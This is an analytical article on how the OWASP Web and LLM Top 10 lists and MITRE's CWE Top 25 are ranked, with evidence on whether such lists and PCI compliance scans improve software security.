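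But these tests measure only part of what the entry covers. OWASP's weakness types for the category include obsolete functions, unmaintained components, components that nobody can update and dependence on components with known flaws. A scanner can spot an old library by its version number, but it would not have spotted the SolarWinds attack, which OWASP gives as an example under the same entry. In that attack, malware reached about 18,000 organisations through updates from SolarWinds, a trusted maker of network management software.

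The severity scores are also based on little evidence. Supply chain failures have the highest average exploit and impact scores on the list, but those averages come from 11 CVE records. In 2021 the category's predecessor had no matching records, so OWASP gave it a default of 5.0 for both scores. The exploit score has since risen to 8.17, but 11 records are too few to show that these flaws have become easier to exploit. A flaw in a popular library usually gets a CVE record under its own weakness type, such as injection, so the few records filed under "unmaintained component" are atypical.

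The best argument for the high rank is therefore the experience of the people who voted for it. They had good reasons, since in 2025 attackers used a compromised supplier of wallet software to steal $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and a self-spreading worm infected more than 500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. But the vote and the test results measure different things, because the voters were probably thinking of attacks like these, while the testers mostly counted neglected components.

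### The dispute of 2017

OWASP adopted much of this process after an argument over a single entry. In the spring of 2017 Dave Wichers, then the project leader, released a draft of that year's edition with a new seventh entry, Insufficient Attack Protection. The entry called for applications to detect, log and block attacks as well as check their input. Williams was still involved in the project, and his company, Contrast Security, sold a runtime application self-protection (RASP) product, which works inside a running application to detect and block attacks.

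Critics complained that little data supported the entry, according to TechBeacon (2017). They also expected organisations to struggle to meet it without buying RASP or a web application firewall, and some accused the project leaders of ulterior motives. The list's standing made the accusation more serious. If auditors and buyers treat an entry as a requirement, and most companies can meet it only by buying a certain type of product, the entry creates customers for the companies that sell that product.

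Williams replied to the critics that anyone could contribute data or comment on the draft, and that few people did. The project had always added some entries on expert advice to address a problem early, such as cross-site request forgery in 2007 and vulnerable components in 2013. People had made the same accusation in 2013 about Aspect, his earlier company. He argued that his companies gained far more from established entries such as SQL injection, and that more than twenty vendors sold RASP. He also thought that leaving applications unable to notice an attack was itself a weakness.

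The 2013 example is his best argument, because the components entry grew into the supply chain entry that half of the survey's respondents put first in 2025. His point about the twenty vendors is weaker, because a company in a crowded market still benefits when an influential list recommends that kind of product to everyone. Even if nobody acted in bad faith, the problem was that a few people with a commercial interest could choose an entry without much data to support it.

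A senior member of staff at OWASP (2017) responded that he had seen no violation of its rules and invited anyone who had seen one to send him the details. He noted that the call for data had been public since May 2016 and that the project had posted the data online. He called the release the most open so far but conceded that the process was not perfect. He also announced working sessions at a summit in London that June. OWASP could not easily have done more, because each project's leaders make its major decisions.

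The final 2017 edition left out Insufficient Attack Protection. After a survey of practitioners, it added Insufficient Logging and Monitoring instead. Both entries describe a missing defence, but a company can record attacks without buying a product to block them.

The project also had four new leaders, Andrew van der Stock, Brian Glas, Neil Smithline and Torsten Gigler, who signed OWASP's final text, which thanks Wichers and Williams. During the dispute, OWASP's staff member had praised Glas for two blog posts analysing the draft's data. The new team reopened the call for data, collected results from 114,000 applications and switched from counting findings to measuring incidence. All four were still lead authors in 2025, with Tanya Janca as a fifth.

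Vendors still have a role. Contrast Security was one of the named data contributors in 2025, and anybody who sells a product that addresses one of the risks can fill in the survey. Vendors also use the results in their marketing. Fortuna, writing for Jscrambler, argues that the supply chain entry covers third-party scripts in visitors' browsers and then recommends his company's tool for monitoring them. But one company would find it much harder to sway some 220 voters than a handful of project leaders.

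### The CWE Top 25

MITRE ranks weaknesses in a more mechanical way. Its list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses uses public CVE records and a formula that MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) sets out in full:

- Frequency = (records for this weakness − fewest records for any weakness) ÷ (most records for any weakness − fewest)
- Severity = (average CVSS score for this weakness − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)
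- Danger score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, so the danger score runs from 0 to 100. The 2025 list draws on 39,080 records published between June 1, 2024 and June 1, 2025. Cross-site scripting ranked first, as it had the year before.

Researchers at NIST, Galhardo and others, argued in 2020 that the formula favours frequency over severity. In an invented example, the most common weakness has 7,001 records with an average CVSS score of 6, a more serious one has 701 records with an average of 9, and the rarest has one record. CVSS scores in the dataset run from 2 to 10. The common weakness gets a frequency of 1 and a severity of 0.5, for a danger score of 50. The more serious one gets a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.875, for a score of 8.75. Even if all its records had the maximum severity, it would score only 10. Record counts determine most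 of the order because they can differ by a factor of thousands, while average severities tend to be close together.

MITRE defends the emphasis on frequency by arguing that if developers are not making a particular mistake, it does not belong on the list. But CVE records count only the mistakes that people have found and reported. A weakness can have few records because developers rarely introduce it or because few researchers look for it, and the formula scores both cases the same way. OWASP tries to address this problem with its survey, but MITRE's formula has no equivalent.

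The formula's results also depend on how people label the records. MITRE flagged 9,468 records whose weakness type looked too vague or possibly wrong. It sent them to the 281 organisations that had published them, with suggestions from a language model tool, and received answers on 2,459. It also stopped converting specific weakness types into broader ones before counting, which alone changed some ranks. CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 records in 2025 and dropped off the list. Under the old rule it would have had 633 and would probably have stayed, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). A reader who compared the two years' lists might wrongly conclude that developers had become better at managing privileges.

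Outsiders can find such problems because MITRE publishes the formula and uses public records. They can repeat the calculation, change one step and see how the ranking changes. This is much harder with OWASP's ranking. However, CVE records mostly describe products that many organisations use. They seldom cover the web applications that companies build for themselves, which are what the Web Top 10 is for.

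### Known exploited vulnerabilities

Neither ranking is based on what attackers have done. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps an unranked catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists specific CVEs. An organisation can check whether it runs an affected product and install the fix, which is a more specific response than it can make to a weakness type.

MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026) describes a ranking made by applying the Top 25 formula only to the exploited vulnerabilities in the catalogue. Of the roughly 39,000 vulnerabilities in the 2025 dataset, 182 were in the catalogue by mid-January 2026. Because there are so few, a ranking based on them is less stable than one based on the whole dataset. MITRE stopped at ten weaknesses because the eleventh had only four records, and beyond tenth place a single additional record could change the order.

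## Has the web list made web applications safer?

OWASP ranks ten risks on the assumption that people who know about them will build safer software. This assumption is hard to test because the list has been free to read since 2003, so there is no obvious group of developers who went without it. Researchers have instead measured how common the listed flaws are and how much a certificate of compliance is worth.

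### The case for the list

The list gives people in different jobs a shared vocabulary. When a tester reports "injection", the programmer who repairs it, the manager who pays for the repair and the customer who asked for the test can all look up the same page. The list also gives training courses a ready-made syllabus.

The list also helps a company decide where to spend its security budget first. MITRE published the first Top 25 with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In an endorsement of that list, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software testing company Veracode, called a prioritised list "the starting point to make software security practical" for companies with limited resources and release dates to meet (MITRE, 2009).

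Steve Christey, who edited the Top 25, made a similar argument on a mailing list for security specialists in January 2009. Although the card industry's use of OWASP's list went against its educational purpose, he thought a list was an important tool for people outside software security because it let them ask for security in measurable terms.

This explains why people like using the list. The list makes applications safer only if it changes how programmers work and their code then contains fewer of the listed flaws.

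### What happened to reported flaws

Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012), in *Have things changed now?*, asked whether web developers had become more careful. Among 39,081 vulnerability records in the US National Vulnerability Database from 1998 to 2009, they found 5,413 reports of cross-site scripting and 4,825 of SQL injection. Every edition of OWASP's list up to then had included both flaws. They expected reports to climb as the flaws became known, then fall as developers learned to prevent them. Reports climbed steeply from 2004 to 2006, but there were about as many in 2009 as in 2006.

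Scholte and colleagues checked whether developers had dealt with the easy flaws, leaving only difficult ones to report. They collected sample attacks for 2,632 of the vulnerabilities and looked for tricks that get past input checks, such as odd capitalisation or encoded characters. Most of the attacks used no such tricks, and the researchers concluded that most of the vulnerable applications had no input checks.

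They also found that the growth came from a larger number of vulnerable applications, most with a single report each, and not from a few bad products. The flat total is hard to interpret because the database does not count all web applications. If their number was growing quickly, the share with vulnerabilities could have fallen even though the number of reports did not change.

Reports also lag behind the code they describe. In the ten open-source applications with the most reports, cross-site scripting flaws that dated from the first release took an average of 4.33 years to be found. A report from 2009 could therefore describe code from about 2005, when many developers had not yet heard of the list. This delay applies to only part of the data, since 61% of the cross-site scripting flaws in those applications first appeared in later versions.

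The difference between SQL injection and cross-site scripting is more informative about the list than the total is. Both flaws come from unchecked input, and OWASP had publicised both for the same length of time. Yet over the years SQL injection shifted towards obscure applications, while cross-site scripting did not. This suggests that the makers of well-known applications had learned to prevent SQL injection. In those ten applications, the average delay for flaws in the first release was also shorter for SQL injection, at two years. Scholte and colleagues explained the difference by the amount of code involved. Only a small part of an application talks to the database, so a developer can find and protect those places, whereas almost any page can display something a user typed. If that is right, awareness helps most when the fix is small and easy to locate.

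### Half of applications still fail

The longest series of measurements comes from Veracode, which scans its customers' software. An application passes Veracode's Top 10 test if the scans find no flaw in any of the ten categories. The table's earlier figures come from *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) and its newest from *2026 State of Software Security* (2026).

| Report | Applications tested | Share passing the Top 10 | Days to fix a flaw |
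|---|---|---|---|
| Volume 1 | 1,591 | 23% | 59 |
| Volume 10 | 85,000 | 32% | 171 |
| Volume 15 (2025) | 457,000 | 52.3% | 252 |
| 2026 | 1.6 million | 50% | 243 |

The Top 10 pass rate more than doubled over fifteen volumes of Veracode's report, then slipped between 2025 and 2026. The three other measures Veracode reported alongside it all improved in that period, including the share of applications with any flaw, which fell from 80% to 78%, and the share with a severe flaw, which fell from 56% to 51%. However, the sample more than tripled in the same year, so a change of two percentage points may reflect new customers more than changes in practice.

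The long-run improvement is less certain than it looks. Veracode says in a footnote that its historical figures use only static scans, which examine code without running it. But the 52.3% pass rate equals 100% minus the 47.7% failure rate for all scan types combined. Another chart in the same report, for static scans alone, appears to show a 68.6% failure rate, which would mean a pass rate of about 31%, no better than in Volume 10. If so, most of the apparent progress over five years comes from a change in which scans Veracode counted.

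Repairs have slowed over the same period. Both recent reports measure the time to fix as a half-life, the time customers take to repair half of the flaws. Severe flaws get little priority, since their half-life in the 2025 report is only about a month shorter than that of other flaws. A ranked list should help most with deciding which flaws to fix first.

Veracode sells the scans and software that repairs the flaws they find, so a growing backlog of flaws is good for its business. That is a reason for caution about the alarming language in its 2026 report, though it would hardly explain the earlier improvement in the pass rate. Veracode's customers already pay for security testing, so the typical web application may well do worse.

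### Other reasons for a fall

Suppose that the pass rate really has risen. The list would still be only one of several possible causes.

Programmers now write less of the risky code themselves because they build on frameworks, which provide ready-made code for jobs such as storing data and displaying pages. Good frameworks also handle dangerous input automatically. According to NVISO, introducing SQL injection or cross-site scripting now "almost requires additional effort from the developers". Programmers who have never heard of OWASP get the same protection. The list may have helped indirectly, since framework developers could read it too, but nobody has measured that.

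Browser changes can also make users safer without improving the pass rate. Since 2020, Chrome has by default withheld cookies from most requests that another site triggers, which blocks many cross-site request forgeries unless the developer overrides the default. The mistake stays in the application's code, where a scanner can still find it, but the attack often fails.

The test also changes whenever OWASP revises the list. Suppose an application's only flaw was cross-site request forgery and its code never changed. It would have failed under the 2013 edition and might have passed in 2017, when OWASP dropped that entry. Under the 2021 edition it would fail again because, as NVISO points out, OWASP now files the flaw under broken access control.

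Veracode partly credits regulation, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for the recent improvement. That law took effect only in December 2024, at the end of the period, so it can at most have encouraged companies to prepare. American rules on government software purchases are a more plausible influence.

Separating these causes would require comparing similar teams, some trained on the list and some not. Neither Veracode nor Scholte and colleagues made this comparison. The most likely explanation for their figures is that the list helped make SQL injection and cross-site scripting notorious, and that frameworks then provided much of the protection against them.

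### Certificates for a shop full of holes

The payment card industry, whose security standard borrowed from the list, offers a more direct test. Shops that take cards online must pass a quarterly scan by an outside company. To find out what passing meant, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop from a popular open-source package and planted 35 flaws in it. An outside scan could in principle detect 29 of these, and the industry's rules required the shop to fix 26 of the 29 before it could be certified.

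They then hired six scanning services. After each scan they fixed only what the service demanded and asked for another scan, until the service certified the shop. The card industry's council had approved four of the services. Two of those four shared one scanning system, so the table gives them a single row.

| Service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
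|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that was still open to attack. They all noticed that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a fix.

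The results were worst for the flaws that link the standard to OWASP's list. Rahaman and colleagues had planted eight of these, under requirement 6.5 of PCI DSS. Scanner 2 found two of them and the other services found none. Every certified version of the shop still had SQL injection holes in both login forms, as well as the planted cross-site scripting flaw. None of the six services detected either kind of flaw, thirteen years after MasterCard cut its scanning requirement to just these two.

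The services evidently tried to find the flaws they missed, since each sent the shop about 24,000 to 147,000 requests. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better on those flaws, though one of them, ZAP, found one of the two SQL injection holes.

Scanner 2 also reported a SQL injection flaw that did not exist. The shop's currency menu recorded whatever the scanner sent, and the scanner's test counted this as evidence that the database had accepted the input. To get the certificate, the researchers rewrote harmless code while the real holes in the login forms stayed open. Even a conscientious shop owner who followed every instruction would have ended up with this kind of checkbox compliance.

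In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have kept them from being certified. This figure is harder to interpret than the results from the planted shop, because the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, as banks require, but could not confirm it. To avoid disrupting working shops, they also did not test for SQL injection or most other flaws in the applications' own code. The most common serious finding, on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere. More alarming faults were rarer. For instance, 14% of the sites failed to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 5% exposed their databases to the internet.

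Six services are a small sample, and the researchers did not study the on-site audits that large merchants undergo. Most online shops never have an audit and rely on the scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. In the longest version of the questionnaire, for merchants that store card data, a scanner could verify only 31 of the 340 answers.

### Following a standard to the letter

A stricter certificate would not solve everything, because a company can meet every requirement and still be insecure. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security gaps in three American standards: PCI DSS version 3.2, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and one of the standards for the electricity grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line and asked what could go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what the text required.

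The researchers found 148 problems, 46 of them in PCI DSS. Most of the PCI problems were requirements that lacked the detail needed to meet them securely. For example, the standard required companies to correct weaknesses found in penetration tests but set no deadline. A card industry assessor told the researchers that companies often put off these repairs, then assign one or two people to the work for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

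Two items rewarded companies for doing less, because assessors made extra checks only if a company had installed certain optional protections. A company without them could not fail those checks. The researchers considered these problems low risk. The tax rules required organisations to change passwords regularly, although research had shown that this leads people to write them down next to their computers.

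Stevens and colleagues showed 49 of the problems to four compliance specialists, who confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 plausible and rejected three. The PCI specialist confirmed 18 of 20, but the electricity specialist, who had helped to write the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine and said that companion standards covered many of the gaps. Only one specialist reviewed each of these two standards, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Organisations also do more than the standards require. New York City's cyber command, which supplied the two tax-data specialists, already had protections against several of the problems.

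All four specialists, however, had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. This matters for the Web Top 10, although neither study tested that document. PCI DSS 3.2 had 851 controls written for assessors to check, and it still left gaps when people read it literally. The Web Top 10 is a list of ten headings written to raise awareness, so it leaves far more to the reader's judgement.

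Perhaps the best-known case is the retailer Target, which auditors certified as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013. Two months later, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards. The breach shows that a certificate offers little protection by itself, though one breach cannot show that compliance is useless, since some companies may have avoided breaches because they complied.

PCI DSS version 3.2 applied its safeguards only to the part of a company's network that held card data, which could leave attackers a way in through the rest. The study's researchers reported this, and the group drafting version 4 told them it had adopted their recommendation.

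### Which entries can a penetration test cover?

A buyer might pay for a penetration test because a skilled person can find flaws that an automatic scan misses. NVISO examined how much of the 2025 list such a test can cover, assuming a tester from outside the company who has access to the application but normally not to its code or servers.

| Entry | What an outside tester can find | What usually stays out of reach |
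|---|---|---|
| 1. Broken Access Control | Many flaws, by altering requests | Anything that depends on knowing who should see what, unless staff explain it |
| 2. Security Misconfiguration | Missing browser protections, open ports, default pages | Passwords and keys written into the code |
| 3. Software Supply Chain Failures | Outdated components with known flaws | How the company builds and delivers its software |
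| 4. Cryptographic Failures | Weak or missing encryption of web traffic | How the application stores data |
| 5. Injection | Most flaws, even without the code | Some cases that only the code reveals |
| 6. Insecure Design | Some of the consequences | Whether the design caused them |
| 7. Authentication Failures | Most flaws, such as weak password rules | Complex login schemes, without specialist knowledge |
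| 8. Software or Data Integrity Failures | Mainly unsafe handling of packaged data | Most of the rest |
| 9. Logging & Alerting Failures | Very little | Whether anybody notices an attack |
| 10. Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | Some flaws, often by accident | Faults that no other test happens to trigger |

NVISO puts insecure design and logging outside the normal scope of a penetration test. A test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent a design mistake, and testers often work on a copy of the application where logging may be set up differently from the real system.

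A test report can mention all ten entries even if the tester didn't examine them all to the same depth. A reader who sees "no findings" beside Logging & Alerting Failures should check whether the tester examined that entry at all. Giving the tester the source code would help with several entries, but for insecure design the company would do better to have its plans reviewed before programming starts.

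### The argument against top-ten lists

Critics predicted many of these problems. When MITRE and SANS published the Top 25 in January 2009, Gary McGraw, chief technology officer of the software security company Cigital, responded in InformIT with *Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don't Work* (2009). He conceded that lists get programmers thinking about attackers and that almost any attention to software security was welcome, but he objected to what happens after that.

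McGraw complained that lists focus on bugs in code and neglect design flaws, which he thought caused about half of all security defects. For example, a shop that lets anybody reset a password by giving the customer's date of birth has a design flaw, even if its programmers wrote the page carefully. Twelve years later, OWASP effectively accepted the point by adding insecure design to the Web Top 10. NVISO counts configuration and design as half of the current list. But a heading alone does not give anyone a way to check a design, as the table above shows.

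McGraw also argued that programmers need not memorise hundreds of bugs, since software could look for them. The scanners that certified the planted shop are a reason for caution, although McGraw meant static analysis tools. These read an application's code, so they can detect a careless database query directly instead of inferring it from outside.

He also objected that lists suit auditors better than developers. He thought it cheaper to teach people how to build software properly than to teach them an endless series of things not to do, and he wanted tests to follow from an application's own security requirements. The specialists who spoke to Stevens and colleagues support his point about auditors. The evidence for his view of training is weaker. After six years of publicity for the list, most of the reported applications still lacked basic input checks, but nobody knows how many of their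 developers had taken a course on the list, or would have taken a better one.

A reader who commented on the blog of the security writer Bruce Schneier (2009) thought McGraw was asking too much. The reader argued that OWASP's list exists to call attention to ten common problems and does so, "Therefore, it works." He worked in a small team and wanted to know where else he should start. That is a fair reply on behalf of people with no security department, and it judges the list by its stated purpose. It does not justify an auditor using the same list to decide whether a company is secure.

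McGraw's most practical complaint was that a general list does not account for differences between organisations. A company's most troublesome bugs depend on its programming languages, habits and business, and he said a company would be "very lucky" if its real top ten matched a published one. He added that security metrics based on such lists would be misleading.

In *BSIMM*, a discussion on the same mailing list that March, Christey (2009) asked McGraw why, if such lists were so bad, BSIMM recommended keeping a "top N bugs list". BSIMM is a model of how companies run software security, which McGraw and his colleagues had built by studying real programmes. McGraw (2009) answered that BSIMM meant a list for one particular organisation, which scans its own code until it finds its most common bug, trains its people to stop making it, and then turns to the next one. He admitted that some of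 the companies in the study had drawn up their lists without such data.

This exchange narrowed the disagreement to whether a list drawn up for everybody was worth having, since both men accepted ranking as a method. McGraw's version is better for any company that has the data, but a company starting out has none, and Christey's argument is strongest for those companies. The Top 25 team also tried to address part of the objection. According to CERIAS's *Making the CWE Top 25, 2010 Edition* (2010), they produced a separate ranking for teachers, which gave extra weight to weaknesses that are hard to explain or that help students understand other weaknesses.

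McGraw was right about metrics. Veracode's pass rate is based on a top-ten list, and it can change when OWASP revises the categories or Veracode's mix of scans changes, even if the software stays the same.

He also complained that lists mix different kinds of things. For example, a well-known book listed buffer overflows, a specific programming mistake, beside a general failure to protect network traffic. OWASP has since added to this mixing by merging old entries. This hardly matters for a course, but it makes counting harder.

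### Finding nothing wrong

Ken van Wyk, a security consultant who had contributed to the Top 25, praised the new list but warned against what he called "negative validation", which means checking something against a list of known bad things and assuming it is safe if none turns up. Positive validation accepts only what is known to be acceptable. For the search box of an online shop, negative validation would reject a list of dangerous characters, while positive validation would accept only letters, digits and spaces. Positive validation would therefore also block a dangerous character that was missing from the list.

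The same reasoning applies to an audit, and van Wyk had already seen auditors use another SANS list as a mere checklist. He worried about flaws missing from the list, but the experiment with the planted shop suggests a worse problem, because the scanning services certified the shop even though it had flaws on the list.

Route Fifty's *List creates software security squabble*, a reply to McGraw and other critics, defended the Top 25 as a useful tool but not a complete solution. Any list leaves things out, and removing the worst flaws always leaves the next worst at the top. One critic had objected that fixing 25 errors would stop only amateurs. The article replied that serious attackers also prefer easy targets, so removing the easy flaws makes them work harder.

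The data from Scholte and colleagues fit that reply, since most of the attacks they collected needed no skill at evading defences. There were still many simple flaws to fix, and a short list of well-known ones was a sensible place to begin. But attacks get harder only when someone repairs the flaws, and a shop could get its card-industry certificate without repairing them.

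## Who decides the order of the LLM list, and how?

OWASP ranks web risks mainly from test results on millions of applications. No such results existed for LLM applications in 2023, so the people who made the first LLM list ranked the risks by voting. They added incident data for the 2026 edition, but the vote still carries three quarters of the weight.

### The 2023 and 2025 editions

Steve Wilson started the list in spring 2023, when he was chief product officer at Contrast Security. He had been collecting research papers on language model security and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT some entries from the Web Top 10 and asked it to draft a similar list for LLMs, as he recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who created the web list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for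 the Future of AI Security*, Wilson worked on this first version alone over a weekend, and OWASP approved the project in May.

He had far more help with the first public edition. According to OWASP (2023), members brainstormed for a month, then wrote up 43 threats. They cut these to ten in several rounds of voting, and small teams then examined each entry. OWASP credits nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors. Wilson said in Security Boulevard's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) that just under 500 people were on the project's main Slack channel, so OWASP's figure of nearly 500 probably counts everyone who had joined it.

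Work on the 2025 edition took most of 2024. Early that year the project ran a survey, and Wilson said in an article reposted by malware.news that respondents worried most about data privacy. Members then proposed 34 candidates, and voting opened on June 16, according to an OWASP newsletter (2024). The original timetable (OWASP, 2024) set publication for October 1, but a further vote ran until October 15 and the edition came out in November. Sensitive information disclosure moved up to second place, which fits the survey.

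In ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, Sandy Dunn, who worked on that edition, said the group merged insecure plugin design into supply chain, and model theft into unbounded consumption. This made room for two new entries, system prompt leakage and vector and embedding weaknesses. OWASP (2024) says the community had asked for both. Dunn described the process as democratic, with voting, polling and discussion of remaining disagreements. Some members wanted a longer list, but she argued for ten because she would find 20 overwhelming.

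### Twenty candidates for ten places

Lambros and Wilson report that the 20 candidates for 2026 were ten entries from the previous edition, six new risks and four narrower risks that the working group folded into one of the first ten. The published list has the same ten entries as in 2025, with one renamed. Voters had ranked two of the new candidates fourth and seventh, but the group held back all six. The vote therefore affected the order of the list but did not determine which risks were on it.

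Lambros and Wilson describe how the order came about:

1. About 29 practitioners scored each candidate for importance. The scores gave each candidate a median rank.
2. Lambros and Wilson estimated how often each type of incident occurs, using their corpus of public incident records.
3. They put the ranks and the incident rates on one scale by converting each to a z-score, which is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. An entry with an average rate gets 0, and one well above average might get 1.5.
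4. They multiplied the vote's z-score by 0.75 and the incidents' z-score by 0.25, added the two, and sorted the entries from highest to lowest.

A folded entry adds its incidents to those of its parent entry. Votes cannot be added in the same way, so the parent takes the better of the two ranks. If voters put the parent ninth and the folded entry fifth, the parent counts as fifth. Folding can therefore raise a parent's position but never lower it, which gives broad entries an advantage.

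Three of the ten entries skip the last step and are ranked by the vote alone: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. Almost all the records for these three come from one kind of source, so Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many real cases their classifier, the software that sorted the records, had missed.

### When a quarter weight changes the order

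In this invented example, voters ranked 20 candidates, and three made the list. To keep the arithmetic short, the z-scores use only these three.

| Invented example | Entry A | Entry B | Entry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank in the vote | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Incidents on record | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Vote, as a z-score | 1.39 | −0.46 | −0.93 |
| Incidents, as a z-score | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents | 0.86 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
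| Final position | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Voters ranked B slightly ahead of C, but C has four times as many incidents, which is enough to move it past B but not past A.

The vote has three times the weight of incidents, so incidents can reverse the order of two entries only if their incident gap is more than three times their vote gap. B and C are 0.46 apart in the vote, so their incident gap has to exceed 1.39, and it is 2.12. A and C are 2.31 apart in the vote, so their incident gap would have to exceed 6.9.

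If C were one of the vote-only entries, its 40 incidents would count for nothing. It would score −0.93 and finish last.

Lambros and Wilson also tried a simpler blend, which uses the order of the entries by incidents but ignores how far apart they are. The two methods gave much the same order except at the top, where the simpler one put sensitive information disclosure ahead of prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson therefore report these two risks as joint leaders, while the published list has prompt injection first.

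### Why a quarter?

According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders explain in the 2026 document that they see the list as a consensus product and did not want a single noisy year of incident data to override practitioners' judgment. They gave the data a quarter of the weight because that is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident record differ widely, but not enough to rewrite the list. Lambros and Wilson add that public databases miss some kinds of incident more than others.

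These are good reasons for giving the incidents a small weight, but they do not justify 0.25 in particular. In the invented example, a weight of 0.15 would leave B ahead of C, and 0.55 would put C first. Lambros and Wilson tested whether better classifiers would change the ranking, but they report no test of other weights. They fixed their statistical model before they saw any results, which limits how much they could tune it. They do not say whether they also fixed the weights in advance.

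Any method of combining two kinds of evidence needs a weight, so the objection that 0.25 is a judgment applies to every alternative. The web list also weights its evidence, since test results fill eight places and a survey fills two. The LLM list instead gives most of the weight to opinion, which is reasonable while the incident records are so patchy. Its weights are also easier to challenge because Lambros and Wilson have published their code and data, which lets a sceptic change the 0.25 and see which entries move.

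### What moved between 2025 and 2026

The 2026 order below follows SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the changes in scope follow Invicti.

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | Move | Position based on | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | none | Vote and incidents | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | none | Vote and incidents | |
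| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 | Vote and incidents | Refers readers to the separate list for agents |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 | Vote and incidents | Adds misplaced trust in files such as models |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 | Vote alone | Adds further training that undoes a model's safeguards |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 | Vote alone | Shifts from outages to runaway costs |
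| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 | Vote and incidents | Adds wrong output that triggers automated actions |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | 8 | down 1 | Vote and incidents | Formerly System Prompt Leakage; now covers all hidden context |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 | Vote alone | None |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 | Vote and incidents | Adds output that controls a terminal or makes an application load a link |

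Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption climbed one place further. The vote alone moved unbounded consumption up. OWASP checked the 2026 ranking against thousands of incidents, but these had no influence on that entry's rise.

Improper output handling fell the most, although its scope grew. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because those above it had become more urgent. But Lambros and Wilson could not distinguish tenth place from seventh, and they identify only excessive agency as having clearly moved.

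The ranking method also changed between the two editions, so some of the changes in rank may have little to do with the risks themselves. Entries in MITRE's Top 25 moved for the same reason when MITRE changed how it counted weakness types.

### Hundreds of practitioners or 29?

Lambros and Wilson report about 29 survey respondents, though trade press coverage could easily lead readers to believe that hundreds of people voted. ReversingLabs, summarising the 2026 document, describes hundreds of practitioners weighing in on what matters most. Invicti contrasts a single year of incident data with the judgment of "hundreds of practitioners". The OWASP GenAI Security Project also credits "hundreds of AI security experts" on its page for the new edition.

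OWASP's hundreds are contributors, who propose, write, review or comment, while the 29 are the people who scored the candidates. IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* (2025) put the contributors at more than 600, from over 18 countries, and they work on many documents besides the Top 10. Both figures can be right, but Invicti's comparison is misleading, because about 29 people made the judgment that carries three quarters of the weight. OWASP's announcement of the edition does not give the number of voters.

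Lambros and Wilson use the votes of 29 practitioners to calculate a range of plausible ranks for each of the 20 candidate risks. The range is first to second for prompt injection and ninth to sixteenth for misinformation. The vote can therefore support the claim that practitioners like these worry much more about prompt injection than about misinformation, but it can't settle the order of two entries in the lower half.

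The vote also can't show what security practitioners in general think. If the 29 voters were a random sample and half of them ranked a certain risk first, the share among all practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Of the 212 people who answered the web list's question on supply chain failures, half put that risk first, and the same calculation gives a range of 43% to 57%. Neither group was a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. More voters would not remove every bias either. Lambros and Wilson point out that practitioners are swayed by what they have read recently and by the previous year's list.

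If the aim is to collect expert judgment rather than poll opinion, 29 well-informed voters may do better than 300 casual ones. But then it matters who the voters are, and Lambros and Wilson don't break them down by job, experience or employer.

### Who runs the project

Three people have led most of this work. Wilson, now at the security company Exabeam, founded the list and sits on the board of the GenAI Security Project. Scott Clinton chairs the project and runs its strategy and operations. Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros co-leads the Top 10 and works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, according to OWASP's profile *Rock Lambrose*, which misspells his name. The wider leadership is more varied, and OWASP's *Core Team Member* includes people from SAP, Salesforce and the health insurer UnitedHealth Group.

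Anyone can join the working groups, and Lambros says most of them have no approval process. But under OWASP's *Project Governance*, only the board, the core team and the leaders of individual initiatives have binding votes on the project's decisions. The board appoints the core team, and the two together elect the board by simple majority, so the leadership largely chooses its own successors.

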